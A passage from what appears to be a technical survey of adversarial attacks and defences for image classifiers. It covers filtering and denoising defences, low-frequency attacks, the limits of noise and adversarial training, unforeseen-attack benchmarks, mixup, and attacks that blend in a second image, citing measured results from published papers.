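The linearity argument doesn't cover filters whose action depends on the image, such as the median filter, which replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbourhood. In a 3 by 3 window, one stray bright pixel cannot be the middle of nine values, so it disappears. On a straight edge, six of the nine values lie on the same side as the centre pixel, so the edge stays sharp. Adding a constant to all nine values adds the same constant to the median. The filter therefore deletes isolated specks and keeps recoloured regions and the outlines of large shapes, including those of a second picture.

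JPEG divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, computes 64 frequency components for each block, and rounds each component to a multiple of a fixed step. At medium quality, the usual steps for brightness are 16 for the block's average component and 99 for the finest one. Raising a whole block by 8 levels moves the average component by 64, exactly four steps, so rounding preserves the change. Random speckle of 8 levels moves every component by about 8. Rounding usually erases this change at the finest frequencies, but the speckle can move a coarser component to the next step.

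Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, measured how well JPEG compression protects an ImageNet classifier against PGD. Without JPEG, the classifier was right on at most 0.5% of attacked images. JPEG raised this to 63.7% when the attack could change each pixel value by 1 level, but only to 27.1% at 8 levels. It also lowered accuracy on unmodified photographs from 78.9% to 75.1%. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes different rounding steps for different frequency bands. This is meant to remove more of the perturbation with less damage to ordinary images, but the method still chooses what to remove by frequency.

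Total variation denoising, which keeps the differences between neighbouring pixels small, weakens small shapes most. For a uniform disc on a plain background, the contrast lost is proportional to the disc's edge length divided by its area, so a disc with a radius of 20 pixels loses a twentieth as much contrast as one with a radius of 1 pixel. Speckle has far more edge relative to its area than a recoloured car door does, so denoising weakens the speckle much more.

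Wavelet methods offer the best chance of removing a faint second image. They split an image into components, each covering a small area and a limited band of frequencies. In a photograph, most of these components are close to zero and a few, along edges, are large. Noise is spread evenly over all of them, so a technique called coring shrinks the small components and keeps the large ones. Simoncelli compared methods on a noisy photograph using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is measured in decibels and is higher when an image is closer to the original. The noisy version scored 22.06. A linear method reached 27.87, coring reached 29.24, and a method that also used the tendency of large components to cluster reached 30.86.

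Coring can change the frog's otherwise fixed share of the blend. Suppose it removes all components below 0.1. A frog edge with a component of 0.6 contributes 0.12 to a 20% blend and survives, but at 10% it contributes only 0.06 and vanishes, unless it falls on a strong edge of the car. Equally faint details of the car vanish too. Coring removes the frog here because it is faint, since a frog's edges cluster just as a car's do. The improvement from 27.87 to 30.86 decibels came from a better description of what photographs look like, which also preserves any second photograph strong enough to register.

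Learned denoisers replace these hand-made rules with rules inferred from examples, which often contain white Gaussian noise. *GAN2GAN* (2019) tested two networks trained on such examples against other kinds of noise, including noise in which each pixel's error depended partly on its neighbours'. Both networks did much worse, and in some of the tests an older, hand-designed filter beat them. *Noisier2Noise* (2019) explains why correlated noise gets through one family of denoisers, which learn to predict each pixel from the pixels around it. These networks leave out independent noise because it can't be predicted, but they reproduce correlated noise because it can be predicted from the surrounding pixels. The pixels in the frog's image are about as predictable from their surroundings as those in the car's. The diffusion models used for purification also learn from Gaussian noise, though they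 have a far richer model of photographs.

A defender can instead train a denoiser on adversarial examples. One such denoiser, developed in 2017 and guided by the classifier's top-level outputs, won the defence track of the NeurIPS 2017 competition, so it is a good test of whether learning removes the dependence on frequency.

### Low-frequency attacks on the competition defences

According to *Guessing Smart* (2018), most of the winning defences in that competition were designed to filter out high-frequency noise. The paper proposes getting round them by drawing an attacker's guesses from Perlin noise, a smooth, cloud-like pattern from computer graphics.

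Earlier low-frequency attacks had worked well, but it was unclear whether the low frequencies helped or the attacker simply benefited from having fewer numbers to search over. To separate these explanations, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, computed each perturbation's frequency components with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses, and set all but a chosen group to zero. One version of the attack kept only the lowest frequencies, and others kept the middle ones, the highest ones or a random selection. All four kept the same number of components, most often as many as in a 128 by 128 block out of 299 by 299, or about 18%.

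The restriction applied throughout the search, so the attack looked for the most damaging perturbation within its band. It used a momentum version of the iterated gradient method, which had done best in the competition. The attack could change each colour value by up to 16/255, the competition's limit, when any wrong answer would do, and by up to 32/255 when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. The experiments used 1,000 images from the competition's development set.

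Sharma and colleagues targeted the four leading defences, each of which placed a preprocessing step in front of a group of classifiers. They replaced these groups with a single adversarially trained network to make the comparison fair.

1. The winner used the trained denoiser guided by the classifier's outputs.
2. The runner-up resized the image at random and padded it.
3. The third-placed defence sheared, shifted, zoomed and rotated the image.
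4. The fourth used median smoothing.

In the most informative test, the attacker had full access to the adversarially trained network but ignored the preprocessing step. Low-frequency perturbations beat unrestricted ones by large margins on average across the four defences. They succeeded as often against the winning denoiser as against the same network without it, even when the attack had to produce one specific answer out of 1,000. Restricting the attack to middle, high or random frequencies worked less well in every setting, so a smaller search cannot explain the result. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, gave similar results to keeping the low frequencies.

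The results also held when the attacker built the perturbations on other networks. Sharma and colleagues found that the defended networks were roughly as vulnerable to these low-frequency perturbations as an undefended one. They conclude that the defences had seemed robust because the attacks used against them were high-frequency. The perturbations stayed within the competition's limit, so a larger allowance does not explain their success.

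An unrestricted attack did better than a low-frequency one against networks without a defence, because ordinary networks have weaknesses at other frequencies too. Restricting the attack to low frequencies also gave no advantage against the adversarially trained network when an attacker with full access had ten steps to find any wrong answer. Attacks aimed at a specific wrong answer failed to transfer to defended networks even at low frequencies. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether low frequencies are inherently hard to defend or whether adversarial training had rarely sampled them.

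At 16/255, the low-frequency perturbations also left noticeable blotches, while the unrestricted attack was hard to see. People could still tell what the photograph showed, so the images remain adversarial examples, but a human reviewer might spot the blotches.

The effect disappeared on CIFAR-10, where every restriction on frequency made the attack weaker. The target was the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, with a limit of 8/255. An attacker with full access succeeded on 54.6% of images when using all frequencies, on 37.0% when restricted to the lowest 8 by 8 components, and on 26.5% with the lowest 4 by 4. The network misclassified 12.9% of the test images without any attack, so changing only 16 broad components still doubled its error rate. Sharma and colleagues suggest that images of 32 by 32 pixels are too small to have a varied spectrum.

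Low frequencies may not be the denoiser's only weakness. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) attacked the denoiser and classifier together, following the gradient through both, and made the classifier give chosen wrong answers with a perturbation limit of only 4/255. The denoiser also works better against some picture-like changes than others, and it was effective against most of the recoloured photographs from *Natural Color Fool*.

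### Patterns made for many views

An attacker can also produce a filter-resistant pattern without choosing any frequencies. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) attacked a detector, a program that finds and labels objects in a scene. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each video. They then searched for one pattern that would hide the sign across the frames from 12 of the videos, and used the rest for checking and testing. A pattern that works at many distances has to survive resizing, which destroys fine detail.

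They then tried two simple defences. One shrank the image to half its resolution and then enlarged it, and the other was total variation denoising. The table shows how many signs the detector found.

| Attack | Unaltered sign | Attacked | Attacked, then resized | Attacked, then total variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made for a single image | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
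| Many views, pattern 1 | 110 of 110 | 1 of 110 | 8 of 110 | 8 of 110 |
| Many views, pattern 2 | 110 of 110 | 10 of 110 | 18 of 110 | 9 of 110 |
| Many views, pattern 3 | 40 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

Both filters undid every attack made for a single image but almost none of those made for many views. Lu and colleagues hypothesise that tiny perturbations work by accumulating many small numerical effects, which are easily disrupted, while obvious patterns work because the network recognises something in them. The experiment can't confirm this, because the patterns made for many views were also much stronger, and that alone might have let them survive filtering.

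The printed versions give weaker evidence because there was less for the filters to repair. Lu and colleagues stuck the patterns on a real sign and drove past it. Across all three patterns, the detector still found the altered sign in 48% of cases, compared with 61% for smaller, ordinary signs nearby. Filtering did not help, with detection at 46% or 49% afterwards.

### Attacks that remove detail

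The defences described so far work by removing something from the image. In *AdvDrop*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2021) made adversarial examples by dropping information already in the image. People can recognise objects from very little detail, as cartoons show, and Duan and colleagues asked whether networks could cope with losing details that people hardly notice. Their attack made networks fail on such images, and the defences they tested were less effective against these than against ordinary adversarial examples.

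An attacker could remove detail as JPEG does, by rounding frequency components, but choose the rounding steps that most increase the classifier's error. The perturbation is then the removed detail with its sign reversed, so it has the picture's frequencies and outlines.

The derivation of the Wiener filter assumes that the noise is unrelated to the image, which is completely false here. If the attacker halves a component, the right correction is a gain of 2, but the Wiener gain never exceeds 1. If the attacker sets the component to zero, no gain can restore it. Median filtering, JPEG compression and total variation denoising would tend to smooth the image further. A generative model could fill in plausible detail, but it might not match the original.

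### Which frequencies carry the attack

Filtering out low frequencies to stop successful low-frequency attacks would damage the picture. Several experiments also show that no single frequency band is responsible for the success of adversarial attacks.

Niu and colleagues gave a hypothetical defender a large advantage by letting it remove parts of the perturbation without changing the photograph. They attacked an ImageNet classifier with PGD and used wavelets to split each perturbation into a coarse band and bands of horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. The table gives the classifier's accuracy at different attack strengths after they removed one or more bands. Without an attack, the accuracy was 79%.

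| Removed from the perturbation | 8 levels | 4 levels | 2 levels | 1 level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse band | 2% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| Horizontal detail | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Vertical detail | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Diagonal detail | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Everything except diagonal detail | 70% | 70% | 70% | 72% |

Removing one band hardly helped, and the coarse band, which a smoothing filter would keep, mattered most. In another test, deleting a random 80% of the values in a perturbation made by the fast gradient sign method at 8 levels raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%. Random deletion leaves some of the perturbation at every frequency, which may be why it helped much less than removing three of the four bands. It also shrinks the perturbation by less than 80%, because the remaining fifth of the values still has about 45% of the original L2 length.

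The frequencies that matter also depend on the training images. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affected a network's output. For ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, these were the high frequencies. For networks trained on ImageNet, or on a reduced version called Tiny ImageNet, they were the low and middle ones. Attacks restricted to one frequency at a time gave similar results. Maiya and colleagues argue that the belief that attacks are mainly high-frequency came largely from experiments on CIFAR-10, where blurring and JPEG compression had shown early success.

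Maiya and colleagues also trained networks on shrunken ImageNet pictures to check whether image size explained the difference, and concluded that the dataset itself was responsible. This counts against Sharma and colleagues' suggestion that CIFAR-10 images are too small, although the two groups measured different things. Maiya and colleagues also report that low-frequency perturbations of ImageNet pictures were imperceptible at a limit of 4/255, a quarter of the limit at which Sharma and colleagues saw blotches.

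The type of network matters too. A convolutional network applies small filters across the image, layer after layer, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention to let every patch influence every other. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked both types. They passed the attacked and clean images through the same low-pass filter, which removes everything above a chosen frequency, and raised the cut-off step by step.

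Chen and colleagues applied low-pass filters to clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. At low cut-offs, convolutional networks were almost as accurate on the attacked images as on the clean ones. As finer detail returned, accuracy on the attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero, so the attack worked mainly through middle and high frequencies. A well-chosen blur helps such a network, but 40% is far below its normal accuracy, and the attacker had not planned for the blur. Vision transformers were 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on attacked images even at the lowest cut-offs, and the attack worked mainly through low and middle frequencies. Chen and colleagues found the same contrast between the two kinds of network on two other sets of small images and with four attack methods, but they did not test full-size photographs.

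Other work on transformers fits this result. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites earlier research in which self-attention acted as a low-pass filter that weakened fine detail from layer to layer. *TESSER* (2025) found that perturbations built on vision transformers transferred better to other networks when a smoothness penalty reduced their high-frequency content.

Some of the disagreement in this literature may come from how researchers measure a perturbation's spectrum. Chen and colleagues compared attacked and clean images by the ratio of their strengths at each frequency, and found the differences mainly at middle and high frequencies, even for adversarially trained networks. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) measured the difference between the images directly for one such network, and found it mainly at low frequencies. Both findings can be true because a photograph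 has so little power at high frequencies that a small addition there produces a large ratio.

Models that combine images with text also show no single frequency band in which they are weak. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) restricted PGD to either low or high frequencies at a limit of 8/255, and both versions were highly effective. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) added equally strong noise at different frequencies and found that accuracy fell most at the frequencies to which each model was most sensitive. A defender could measure and filter out those frequencies, but that would remove the part of the picture the model relies on most.

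## Why training on noise does not cover other changes

A defender who can't filter an attack out of an image can try to make the classifier tolerate it by adding random noise to the training images or by adversarial training. Many defences rely on this tolerance carrying over to changes that were absent from the training images. It carries over to small adversarial perturbations to some extent, but on images with broad changes such as fog or faded contrast, a network trained on noise can be less accurate than one with no defence.

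### Why noise training favours broad structure

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain why noise training helps against small attacks. Suppose a network misclassifies a fraction μ of an image's noisy copies, where the noise has standard deviation σ, and its decision boundary is flat. The nearest error is then at an L2 distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the image, the same formula as for the radius in randomised smoothing. With σ = 0.1 and errors on 1% of copies, that distance is 0.23, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away. Ford and colleagues found that real networks came close to this prediction. Reducing errors in noise should therefore move the boundary further away, and in their tests noise training moderately improved robustness to small attacks.

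By the formula, cutting the error rate tenfold, to 0.1%, increases the distance to the boundary only from 0.23 to 0.31. A 20% blend of two pictures of that size is much farther from the original, at about 3.9.

Noise training also changes what the network looks at. Suppose a linear classifier separates cars from frogs by adding up an image's frequency components, each multiplied by a weight. Assume that the components vary independently, and that one of them has variance v within each class and differs by d between the class averages. The best weight for that component is proportional to d/v. Noise of variance N in the training images raises the variance to v + N, and the best weight becomes proportional to d/(v + N). Noise training therefore multiplies the weight by

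v/(v + N)

which is the Wiener gain again. In this simple model, a noise-trained classifier has a Wiener filter built into its weights, and it lets through the same picture-like changes.

Noise training can also make a classifier easier to fool. Suppose an ordinary classifier picks the car by a margin of 10 points, 6 from broad components and 4 from fine ones. A broad attack that removes 7 points leaves a margin of 3, so it fails. Noise training multiplies the broad components by a gain of 0.94 and the fine ones by 0.06. This shrinks the margin to 5.9 but the attack's effect only to 6.6, so the same attack now succeeds.

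Real networks aren't linear, but they can use both coarse and fine detail. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered photographs. The networks classified over 30% of the pictures correctly when these looked like globs of colour, and over 50% from fine detail that people could hardly see.

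### Fourier heat maps

Yin and colleagues then measured how sensitive a network is at each frequency. They added a single striped wave of fixed L2 length to the test images and recorded the error rate. They repeated this for every wave and plotted the results on a grid, with the broadest waves at the centre, to produce a Fourier heat map. On CIFAR-10, they averaged over 1,000 images and used an L2 length of 4, which is a root-mean-square change of about 32 out of 255 levels in a single colour channel.

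One study compared three networks, one trained normally, one trained on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation up to 0.1, and one trained adversarially. The normally trained network was highly sensitive to perturbations at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both greatly reduced errors at higher frequencies but increased them at the very lowest. Noise training had the same two effects on ImageNet.

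Yin and colleagues found a similar result with random noise confined to a band of frequencies. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two, but the other two did far better on high-frequency noise.

To test the explanation, they trained another network behind a low-pass filter, which removed fine detail from its input. If reliance on broad structure causes the weakness, this network should have it too, even though it was not trained on noise. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of corrupted test images, averaged over five strengths of each corruption. Shot noise is the grain seen in photographs taken in poor light.

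| Test images | Ordinary | Noise training | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 89.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% |

The filtered network improved on noise and blur and got worse on fog and contrast, as the explanation predicts. It lost less on fog than the other two networks did, so filtering doesn't fully explain their losses there.

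A heat map also helps an attacker pick the wave that lowers accuracy the most. Yin and colleagues report that adding certain waves of length 24 to ImageNet photographs cut accuracy below 10%, while people could still tell what the photographs showed. The attacker needs no gradients and can use the same wave on every image.

### Fog and contrast

Averaging accuracy over the five corruption strengths hides the worst cases, but Ford and colleagues report CIFAR-10-C accuracy at each strength for an ordinary network, an adversarially trained network, and two networks trained on different amounts of noise.

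| Test images | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Noise, σ up to 0.1 | Noise, σ up to 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast, mildest | 94.73% | 86.65% | 90.51% | 76.45% |
| Contrast, most severe | 85.66% | 55.29% | 19.36% | 17.98% |
| Fog, mildest | 94.90% | 86.75% | 91.53% | 78.87% |
| Fog, most severe | 76.58% | 44.17% | 38.01% | 24.04% |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy by about nine points even on unmodified images. This explains most of its loss on the mildest corruptions, but not its 30-point loss on the most severe contrast change. Noise training did far worse on that contrast change, with accuracy not much above the 10% expected from guessing.

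However, the size of the loss depends on which ordinary network is the baseline. Ford and colleagues' ordinary network averaged 92.2% across the contrast tests, while Yin and colleagues' averaged only 82.3%, so adversarial training looks 15 points worse in the first study and 5 points worse in the second.

Lowering the contrast moves every pixel value towards the image's average. Like the attacks that remove detail, this takes away part of the picture. A network that has learned to ignore faint variation as noise may well ignore a faded picture too, which would explain why noise training does so badly on low-contrast images.

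On ImageNet images with the most severe fog, noise training lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 39.6%. On the publicly released test files, which had been JPEG-compressed, the ordinary network scored 42.9% and the noise-trained network 40.3%. The gap was smaller because compression hurt the ordinary network more, so part of the apparent benefit of noise training on those files comes from tolerance of compression artefacts.

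Training on low-frequency noise can make a network less accurate on fog, even when the noise matches fog's average strength at each frequency. Yin and colleagues measured those strengths and made random noise to match, which they call fog noise. A network trained on it became more robust to single low-frequency waves but did worse than the ordinary network on actual fog at every strength. Its accuracy was 90.90% on the lightest fog, compared with 96.06% for the ordinary network, and 46.26% on the heaviest, compared with 74.29%.

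A mismatch in strength can't explain this, because the network also lost almost 13 points at the middle strength, the level for which the paper shows fog's spectrum. One difference is phase, which a spectrum omits. In fog the waves line up into a smooth haze, while fog noise gives each wave an independent random strength. Fog also reduces contrast, so part of the change depends on the picture underneath, whereas fog noise doesn't depend on the picture. Two disturbances with the same average spectrum can therefore require a classifier to handle quite different changes.

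Yin and colleagues suggest a further reason, though only as a hypothesis. A network can learn to ignore a photograph's weak fine detail with little loss, but it can't ignore broad structure without losing much of the object. This is plausible, and in their filtering experiments, accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones.

### Attacks outside the norm ball

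Adversarial training sometimes makes a network worse even at tolerating noise. Ford and colleagues tested networks on handwritten digits with pepper noise, which overwrote each pixel with a probability of 0.2. An ordinary network classified 81.4% of the digits correctly, and an adversarially trained one only 27.5%. The adversarially trained network appears to have learned to round pixel values to black or white, which undoes small changes but can't undo a few large ones.

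The original version of ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues' benchmark for unforeseen attacks, scored each network against six attacks not used in its training. A score of 100 means that the network was as accurate against an attack as a network trained on it. Adversarial training with an L-infinity limit of 4 levels scored 72.1 against L-infinity attacks and averaged 42.3 against the six others. With a limit of 32 levels, the score against L-infinity attacks rose to 88.1, but the average against the others fell to 31.8. Someone who tested only L-infinity attacks would have concluded that the stronger training was better.

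The stronger training also lowered accuracy on unmodified images, from 83.9% to 70.8%, but this can't be the whole explanation. A network trained with a large L2 limit was only 68.3% accurate on unmodified images and still scored 50.5 against the six attacks. L2 training helped substantially against every attack except fog. Training against L2 and L-infinity attacks together took twice the computation and raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9.

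*Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) presents an expanded version of the benchmark. Its main score is the average accuracy under eight attacks. Each attack uses the gradient to find the most damaging values for its adjustable settings, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes. The table gives results for three versions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. The last column shows how well people scored when picking the right label from a list, on a subset of 200 categories.

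| Attack | Ordinary | L-infinity training, 8/255 | L2 training, 5 | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG: alters the compressed image | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% | 93.4% |
| Elastic: warps the image | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 92.0% |
| Wood: overlays wavy rings | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% | 91.4% |
| Glitch: shifts colours within bars | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 80.2% |
| Kaleidoscope: overlays coloured polygons | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 93.0% |
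| Pixel: averages blocks of pixels | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% | 92.6% |
| Snow: adds snowflakes | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 90.0% |
| Gabor: overlays striped noise | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 93.4% |
| Average | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% | |

The two adversarially trained networks kept 38.9% and 34.1% accuracy against ordinary gradient noise at 4/255. Some of that protection carried over to warping, rings and snow, but hardly any to polygons or striped noise. People had little trouble with any attack except Glitch, where they marked 16% of the images as corrupted or ambiguous.

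Kang and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but its advantage in this table comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Without that attack, the L-infinity network averages 10.4% and the L2 network 10.2%. Two larger networks trained with an L-infinity limit of 4/255 scored 39.0% and 52.6% on JPEG, so not all L-infinity training is this weak against it.

Adversarial training transferred much better on CIFAR-10, where training with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 raised average accuracy under the unforeseen attacks from 7.4% to 39.8%. CIFAR-10 is an easier problem, with small images and only ten categories, but the result is evidence against the claim that adversarial training protects only inside its own norm ball.

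DINOv2, a large vision transformer that learned from a huge collection of unlabelled images without adversarial training, had the best score on ImageNet, 27.7%. This suggests that better general training helps, but the figure may be too high. DINOv2's accuracy was 15.3% under the standard PGD attack at 4/255 and zero under a stronger set of attacks. The same stronger attacks lowered the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight unforeseen attacks also use PGD to find their settings, so a better search might lower DINOv2's score on them too.

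Training a detector against one kind of gradient noise can fail to protect it even against another kind. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports attack success rates against five detectors of faked images after adversarial training. Against detectors trained on PGD, that attack succeeded at most 0.3% of the time, but the fast gradient sign method still succeeded 7% to 43% of the time. This is surprising, because PGD is essentially the same method repeated in smaller steps. PGD succeeded 8% to 72% of the time against detectors trained on the fast method, and 39% to 66% of the time against those trained on FPBA, an attack aimed at detectors of generated images.

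### Training on blended images

Mixup is a harder case for the argument, because it trains the network on blends of two photographs, the kind of change that noise training leaves out. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, take two random training images with their labels and form

image = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

label = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. For a blend of 80% car and 20% frog, the correct answer in training is a probability of 0.8 for "car" and 0.2 for "frog", and the loss is lowest when the network gives exactly those probabilities. A network that always did so would keep "car" as its leading answer until the frog made up half of the picture. Plain blending at 20% would then never fool it.

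Zhang and colleagues found that mixup brought networks closer to this behaviour. On blends of two training images, networks trained with mixup less often predicted a class that matched neither image. Mixup also reduced a ResNet-50's error rate on unmodified ImageNet photographs from 23.6% to 22.1% after long training.

Low average error on random blends doesn't protect against an attacker who chooses the blend. Suppose a random second picture blended in at 20% fools the network one time in a hundred. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 pictures would succeed on 63% of images. Attempts on the same image are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. But the attacker can also vary the blend within an image, showing more of the second picture wherever that is most likely to fool the network, while Mixup uses one blending ratio, λ, for the whole image.

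The gap between random and chosen changes grows when gradients are used to choose them. In one test, Kang and colleagues compared 1,000 random guesses per image with a gradient search over the same kinds of change. Accuracy was 74.1% under random guessing and 7.2% under the gradient search.

The claims for mixup's robustness are strongest for single-step attacks. Zhang and colleagues found smaller gradients between training images with mixup, so one step along the gradient changes the loss less. A multi-step attack recomputes the gradient after every step and can leave the region between training images.

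Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018) state this limit in *Manifold Mixup*. Their version of mixup mixes the activations of two images at a randomly chosen layer, along with their labels. In one network, it lowered the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 4.8% to 3.0%, compared with 3.8% for ordinary mixup. They report better robustness to single-step attacks and take this as evidence that the decision boundary has moved away from the data in some directions. They add that full robustness would require moving it away in all directions.

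CutMix, a relative of mixup, pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and mixes the labels to match. A ResNet-50 trained this way had 0.5% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at 4/255. Its accuracy across the eight unforeseen attacks averaged 6.1%, higher than with ordinary training but lower than with either form of adversarial training.

ImageNet-UA includes an attack called Mix, which blends in a picture of another class and optimises the strength of the blend at each pixel. Mix would be the most direct test of whether training on random blends protects against optimised ones, but it isn't one of the eight attacks in the headline score.

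### More varied training images

If noise training fails because it is too narrow, a defender can train on many different changes. AutoAugment applies a varied mix of image transformations, which an automated search selected for accuracy on unmodified images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because their test set, CIFAR-10-C, contains both. AutoAugment still had the best average accuracy of the methods they compared, at 86%, compared with 77% for ordinary training, 83% for noise training and 81% for adversarial training. It scored 94.6% on fog and 95.3% on contrast, avoiding the losses that noise training causes. It did worse than ordinary training only on pixelation.

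The ImageNet heat map for AutoAugment showed the widest region of low error around the lowest frequencies. But errors increased at some other frequencies, so Yin and colleagues conclude that the network isn't strictly more robust than an ordinary one.

They also trained networks on all but one of the corruptions in the set and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy on unseen impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, rose from 54.3% to 90.2%, probably because the training images included other kinds of noise. On unseen fog it rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%. Training on more kinds of corruption helps most when one of them resembles the corruption being tested.

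Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment on random corruptions, not on attacks designed to defeat it. The same limit applies to adding Fourier patterns during training, at least in the form of fog noise. This training made the network more robust to single waves but worse on fog. Kang and colleagues tested three other methods against the eight ImageNet-UA attacks, using both random and optimised settings. AugMix combines several randomly altered copies of the same photograph, and DeepAugment passes photographs through randomly distorted image-processing networks. All the networks in the table are versions of ResNet-50.

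| Training | Random settings | Optimised settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity 8/255 | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 5 | 43.2% | 13.9% |

Varied augmentation does best on random changes, but the ranking almost reverses when an attacker chooses the changes, with adversarial training doing best. Mixup did better under attack than the other two augmentation methods, but the network still misclassified more than 95% of images.

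AugMix did better on the original version of the benchmark, where it raised the average score from 13.2 to 23.2. It roughly doubled the scores against snow and striped noise, and raised the score against warping from 24.9 to 38.8. In that version, the attacker had the harder task of producing a particular wrong answer, and scores were measured relative to a network trained on each attack. Even on that easier scale, the score against the JPEG attack stayed at 1.8.

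Augmentation seems more useful alongside adversarial training than in place of it. PixMix blends training photographs with complex patterns such as fractals. On CIFAR-10, it scored only 15.0% by itself under the unforeseen attacks, but adding it to adversarial training at 8/255 raised the average from 41.4% to 47.4%. Accuracy on unmodified images, which usually falls when protection increases, also rose from 84.3% to 87.1%.

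## Attacks that mix in a second image

Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of two photographs. Attackers can combine photographs less visibly, or use a second photograph to design a perturbation without blending any of that photograph into the first.

### Ways of mixing

Suppose an attacker wants to blend the frog into the image of the red car. Taking a weighted average of the two images' pixels spreads a faint frog over the whole picture. A blend that is 20% frog lies far outside the usual norm balls, and a linear filter leaves the frog's share at 20%.

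Exchanging frequency bands keeps the car's broad shapes but replaces its fine detail with the frog's. To exchange learned features, a network turns both photographs into arrays of features, combines them and converts the result back into a picture. An attacker can also convert both photographs into the internal code of a diffusion model, copy part of the frog's code into the car's, and use the model to generate an image from the result.

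Other attacks mix images only while computing the perturbation, so the final picture contains no second image and the defender faces an ordinary perturbation. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes Admix, which mixes the input with a small portion of images from other categories. The attacker computes gradients on these mixtures but applies them to the original input. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples Through Mixed Frequency Inputs* similarly mixes in the high-frequency parts of other images, which gives a steadier gradient from step to step.

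The attacker can also use the second image as a target, changing the car image until a network's features for it resemble those for the frog. The attacker adds no frog pixels, but frog-like shapes may still appear. Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, amplified the perturbations from several attacks that made a model identify shoes as a giraffe. Some looked like noise, and others contained giraffe patterns or a giraffe's outline.

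### Swapping frequencies

Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *F-mixup*, start from the premise that people hardly notice high frequencies, while convolutional networks use them to make predictions. If a is the first photograph and b the second, the attacked image is

(a without a chosen band) + (the same band of b)

The attacker needs only the label that the target network gives each attempt, not the network's gradients. The car stays recognisable because the attack does not change the low frequencies, which contain most of a photograph's power.

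The perturbation is the chosen frequency band of b − a, and it can still be large in L2 norm. In a photograph that follows the 1/f² law, frequencies above half the maximum hold about 15% of the power. Swapping all of them moves the image by √0.15, or about 39%, of the distance between the two pictures, which is as far as a 39% blend would move it. An attacker with a tight L2 limit has to use a narrower band.

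A simple filter can also remove the frog from this mixture. If the defender discards every frequency at or above the bottom of the band, the output is identical to a filtered copy of the original car image, so the classifier only has to recognise a blurred photograph. An attacker who expects the filter can move the band to lower frequencies, but this makes the frog easier to see.

Li and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with F-mixup, plain blending and three other attacks, and report that F-mixup had great advantages over the rest. They also found that deeper networks focus more on high frequencies, and that training with F-mixup protects deep networks against one kind of perturbation. Maiya and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 are more sensitive to high frequencies than those trained on ImageNet, so CIFAR-10 probably favours F-mixup.

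### Transplanting part of a face

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, used a method called latent masking to transplant features between portraits. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influence the classifier, and the attacker turns it into a mask m that is zero everywhere else. The new code is

(1 − m) × code of the first face + m × code of the second face

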